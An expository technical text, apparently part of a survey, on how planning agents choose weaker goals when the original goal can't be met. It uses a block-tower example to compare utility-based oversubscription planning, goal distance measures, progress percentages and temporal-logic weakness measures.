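An agent that knows which joints matter most can skip the list. It goes through the atoms from most to least important and keeps each one it can achieve together with those already kept. This always produces a minimal weakening, but it can give up several atoms to keep the most important one. Suppose the bottom joint matters most and needs two pieces of mortar, the other two joints need one each, and the agent has two pieces. It will cement the bottom joint and leave the other two dry, even if it values those two together more highly.

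### Putting a value on each goal

Oversubscription planning deals with such trade-offs by giving each goal a numerical utility. The main line of research goes back to a 2004 paper by David Smith. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) defines the problem with no goal that the plan must achieve. Instead, every fact has a utility, which may be zero, and the planner looks for the plan whose final state has the highest total utility among plans with a total cost of at most b.

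The tower fits this form if cementing a joint costs 1, every other action costs 0, and b is 1. Each of the three on atoms and three stable-on atoms has a utility of 1. The best reachable states are then complete towers with one cemented joint, which have a utility of 4. The three choices of joint are still tied, but raising the utility of stable-on(A,D) to 2 makes the bottom joint the best one to cement.

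The `on` atoms need their own utilities. If the designer gives utility only to the three atoms in g, an agent that cements B to C and stops does as well as one that completes the tower.

When all six utilities are positive, every optimal plan achieves a minimal weakening, because any plan that achieved a stronger goal from the 27 would have a higher utility. The order doesn't determine which minimal weakening to choose, but a designer can make any of them the best choice by giving its atoms high enough utilities.

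Adding up utilities assumes that the value of one fact doesn't depend on the others. The customer in the previous section pays only for finished stacks, so the designer would have to add a fact such as "the stack is finished" and attach the utility to that.

Del Toro and colleagues study a restricted version in which the agent already has a plan, its budget shrinks, and it may only delete actions. This suits space missions, where operators may prefer skipping a task to uploading a command sequence that nobody has checked. If the agent has the six-action plan for the cemented tower but only one piece of mortar, it can keep the actions that cement any one joint, but it can't replace another cementing action with dry stacking. The best it can do is cement two blocks together. An agent that is free to make a new plan can build a complete tower with the same mortar.

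Even this restricted problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a list of whole numbers into independent goals, each with a cost and a utility equal to its number. If a plan reaches utility T on a budget of T, the numbers for the goals it achieves add up to exactly T, and finding such numbers is a well-known NP-complete problem. So the choice can be hard even when the goals don't interfere with each other.

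In practice, Del Toro and colleagues got much better results than this suggests. They tested 266 problems from 14 domains, with budgets of 25, 50 and 75 percent of the original plan's cost. Their best method, which translates the problem into linear constraints on yes-or-no variables, solved every problem within 30 minutes at every budget, including those with plans of up to 3,537 actions. When goals differed in value, a general oversubscription planner solved 169 of the problems at the tightest budget and 154 at the loosest, where it had more combinations to consider.

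### Measuring how far a goal has moved

If nobody can supply utilities, an agent might measure each candidate's distance from the original goal and choose the nearest. Suppose the agent has blocks A, C and D but no mortar, and can afford either block B or two pieces of mortar. It can build the complete dry tower if it buys B, or a cemented tower of the three lower blocks if it buys mortar. Both goals are minimal weakenings of g, and neither is weaker than the other. In the following table, a lower number means a smaller change to the goal.

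| Measure | Dry tower of four | Cemented tower of three | Nearer to g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps, with on directly above stable-on and nothing above on | 3 | 2 | cemented |
| Steps, with touching and near added above on | 3 | 4 | dry |
| States that satisfy the goal, with four blocks in the domain | 8 | 5 | cemented |
| States that satisfy the goal, with six blocks in the domain | 296 | 361 | dry |

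The step counts depend on how many levels the designer puts in the hierarchy. Dropping the top joint takes two steps if the hierarchy goes from stable-on to on to nothing, but four if touching and near come between on and nothing. Generalizing three atoms from stable-on to on takes three steps either way. The designer can therefore reverse the ranking by adding two predicates that no action uses and no user mentions.

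Counting states avoids that problem but depends on which other objects exist. The cemented tower of three leaves B free, so each extra block gives B more places to be. Adding two unrelated blocks to the table reverses the ranking. Both measures agree with the order, since a strictly weaker goal always has more steps and more states. They are unreliable only when the order can't rank the goals, which is when an agent would need them.

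Counting the atoms added and deleted can rank a weaker goal as closer to the original than a stronger one. MIDCA's change to the tower goal deletes two stable-on atoms and adds two on atoms, for a total of four edits. Retracting the same two stable-on atoms takes only two edits but leaves a much weaker goal, the top joint alone. If the agent first writes out the on atoms that g entails, MIDCA's goal is two deletions away and the top joint alone is four. Ten Cate and colleagues give equivalent queries the same distance by reducing each query to its smallest equivalent form before counting. For the tower, with the background theory taken into account, the smallest form is the one with three atoms, which gives the wrong ranking.

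### Degrees of completion

Another approach is to replace success and failure with a percentage. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, do this for BDI agents, mainly so that an agent can decide which of its goals to continue with. For each effect that a goal is supposed to bring about, they calculate

(current value − initial value) / (target value − initial value),

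and then take an average, which the designer can weight. In their example, a Mars rover surveys a canyon by listing targets and then measuring one of them. When it has the list but no measurement, the goal is 50 percent complete.

Harland and colleagues also estimate effort, by comparing the resources a goal has used with those it may still need. After examining its first rock, the rover has made 49.6 percent of the effort needed to explore the region if the rest takes the fewest resources possible, and 28.6 percent if it takes the most. They caution that effort isn't progress, since an agent can use many resources and achieve little.

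To apply the first measure to the tower, the designer has to decide how much a dry joint counts. If an absent joint counts as 0, a dry one as 50 and a cemented one as 100, MIDCA's tower is 67 percent complete. Under an earlier proposal by Birna van Riemsdijk and Neil Yorke-Smith, an agent can treat a goal as satisfied once progress toward it reaches a set minimum. Lowering the minimum weakens the goal. Any two minimums are comparable, so the agent always has a single minimal weakening, which is the highest minimum it can reach.

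This removes the ties, but the result depends on the values chosen. If a dry joint counts as 50 percent, buying mortar is better than buying block B, because the cemented tower of three is 67 percent complete and the dry tower of four is only 50 percent complete. If a dry joint counts as 80 percent, buying block B is better.

The formula also measures progress since the agent adopted the goal, rather than closeness to it. If all three joints are already dry at the start, cementing one makes the goal 33 percent complete, although the same tower counted as 67 percent complete when the agent started with loose blocks. An agent comparing possible outcomes should therefore measure them all from the same starting point.

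### Requirements that hold over time

Some goals concern a whole run, not only its final state. Temporal logic can express such goals, for example "the joint between A and D is cemented at every moment". If runs can go on forever, infinitely many may satisfy a goal, so counting them doesn't help.

Davide Cavezza and colleagues proposed measuring the weakness of temporal formulas using the Hausdorff dimension, which compares the sizes of infinite sets. For simple "always" requirements, it measures how fast the number of permitted histories grows with their length. If a joint can be absent, dry or cemented at each moment, there are 3ⁿ histories of length n. The requirement "always at least dry" permits 2ⁿ of them, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. "Always cemented" has dimension 0, and with no requirement the dimension is 1.

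The measure can compare requirements when neither implies the other, but it can also give the same value to requirements of different strength. "Always cemented after the first hundred moments" is strictly weaker than "always cemented", yet both have dimension 0 because a finite delay doesn't affect the long-run growth rate. An agent with a deadline might care only about those first hundred moments.

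Other researchers loosen the numeric limits in a requirement while the system is running. Simon Chu and colleagues (2023) study autonomous drones whose features, such as separate safety functions, can conflict. The usual solution is to keep one feature active and switch off the others. Chu and colleagues instead write each feature's requirement in signal temporal logic and temporarily weaken the requirements until the features can operate together.

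A requirement with several numbers can have infinitely many minimal weakenings. Suppose a robot must charge its battery to 80 percent within four hours, but the battery is at 50 percent and gains 5 percentage points an hour. The robot can reach 70 percent in four hours, 75 percent in five or 80 percent in six. Each of these is a minimal weakening, and so is every combination in between.

An agent could add the missing percentage points to the extra time and choose the option with the smallest total. With time in hours, the six-hour option totals 2 and the four-hour option totals 10, so the robot waits. With time in minutes, the totals are 120 and 10, so it stops at 70 percent. To avoid this dependence on units, the designer has to set an exchange rate between time and charge. The robot should keep the deadline and accept 70 percent if an hour's delay is worse than losing five percentage points,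 and wait for 80 percent if it is less bad than that.
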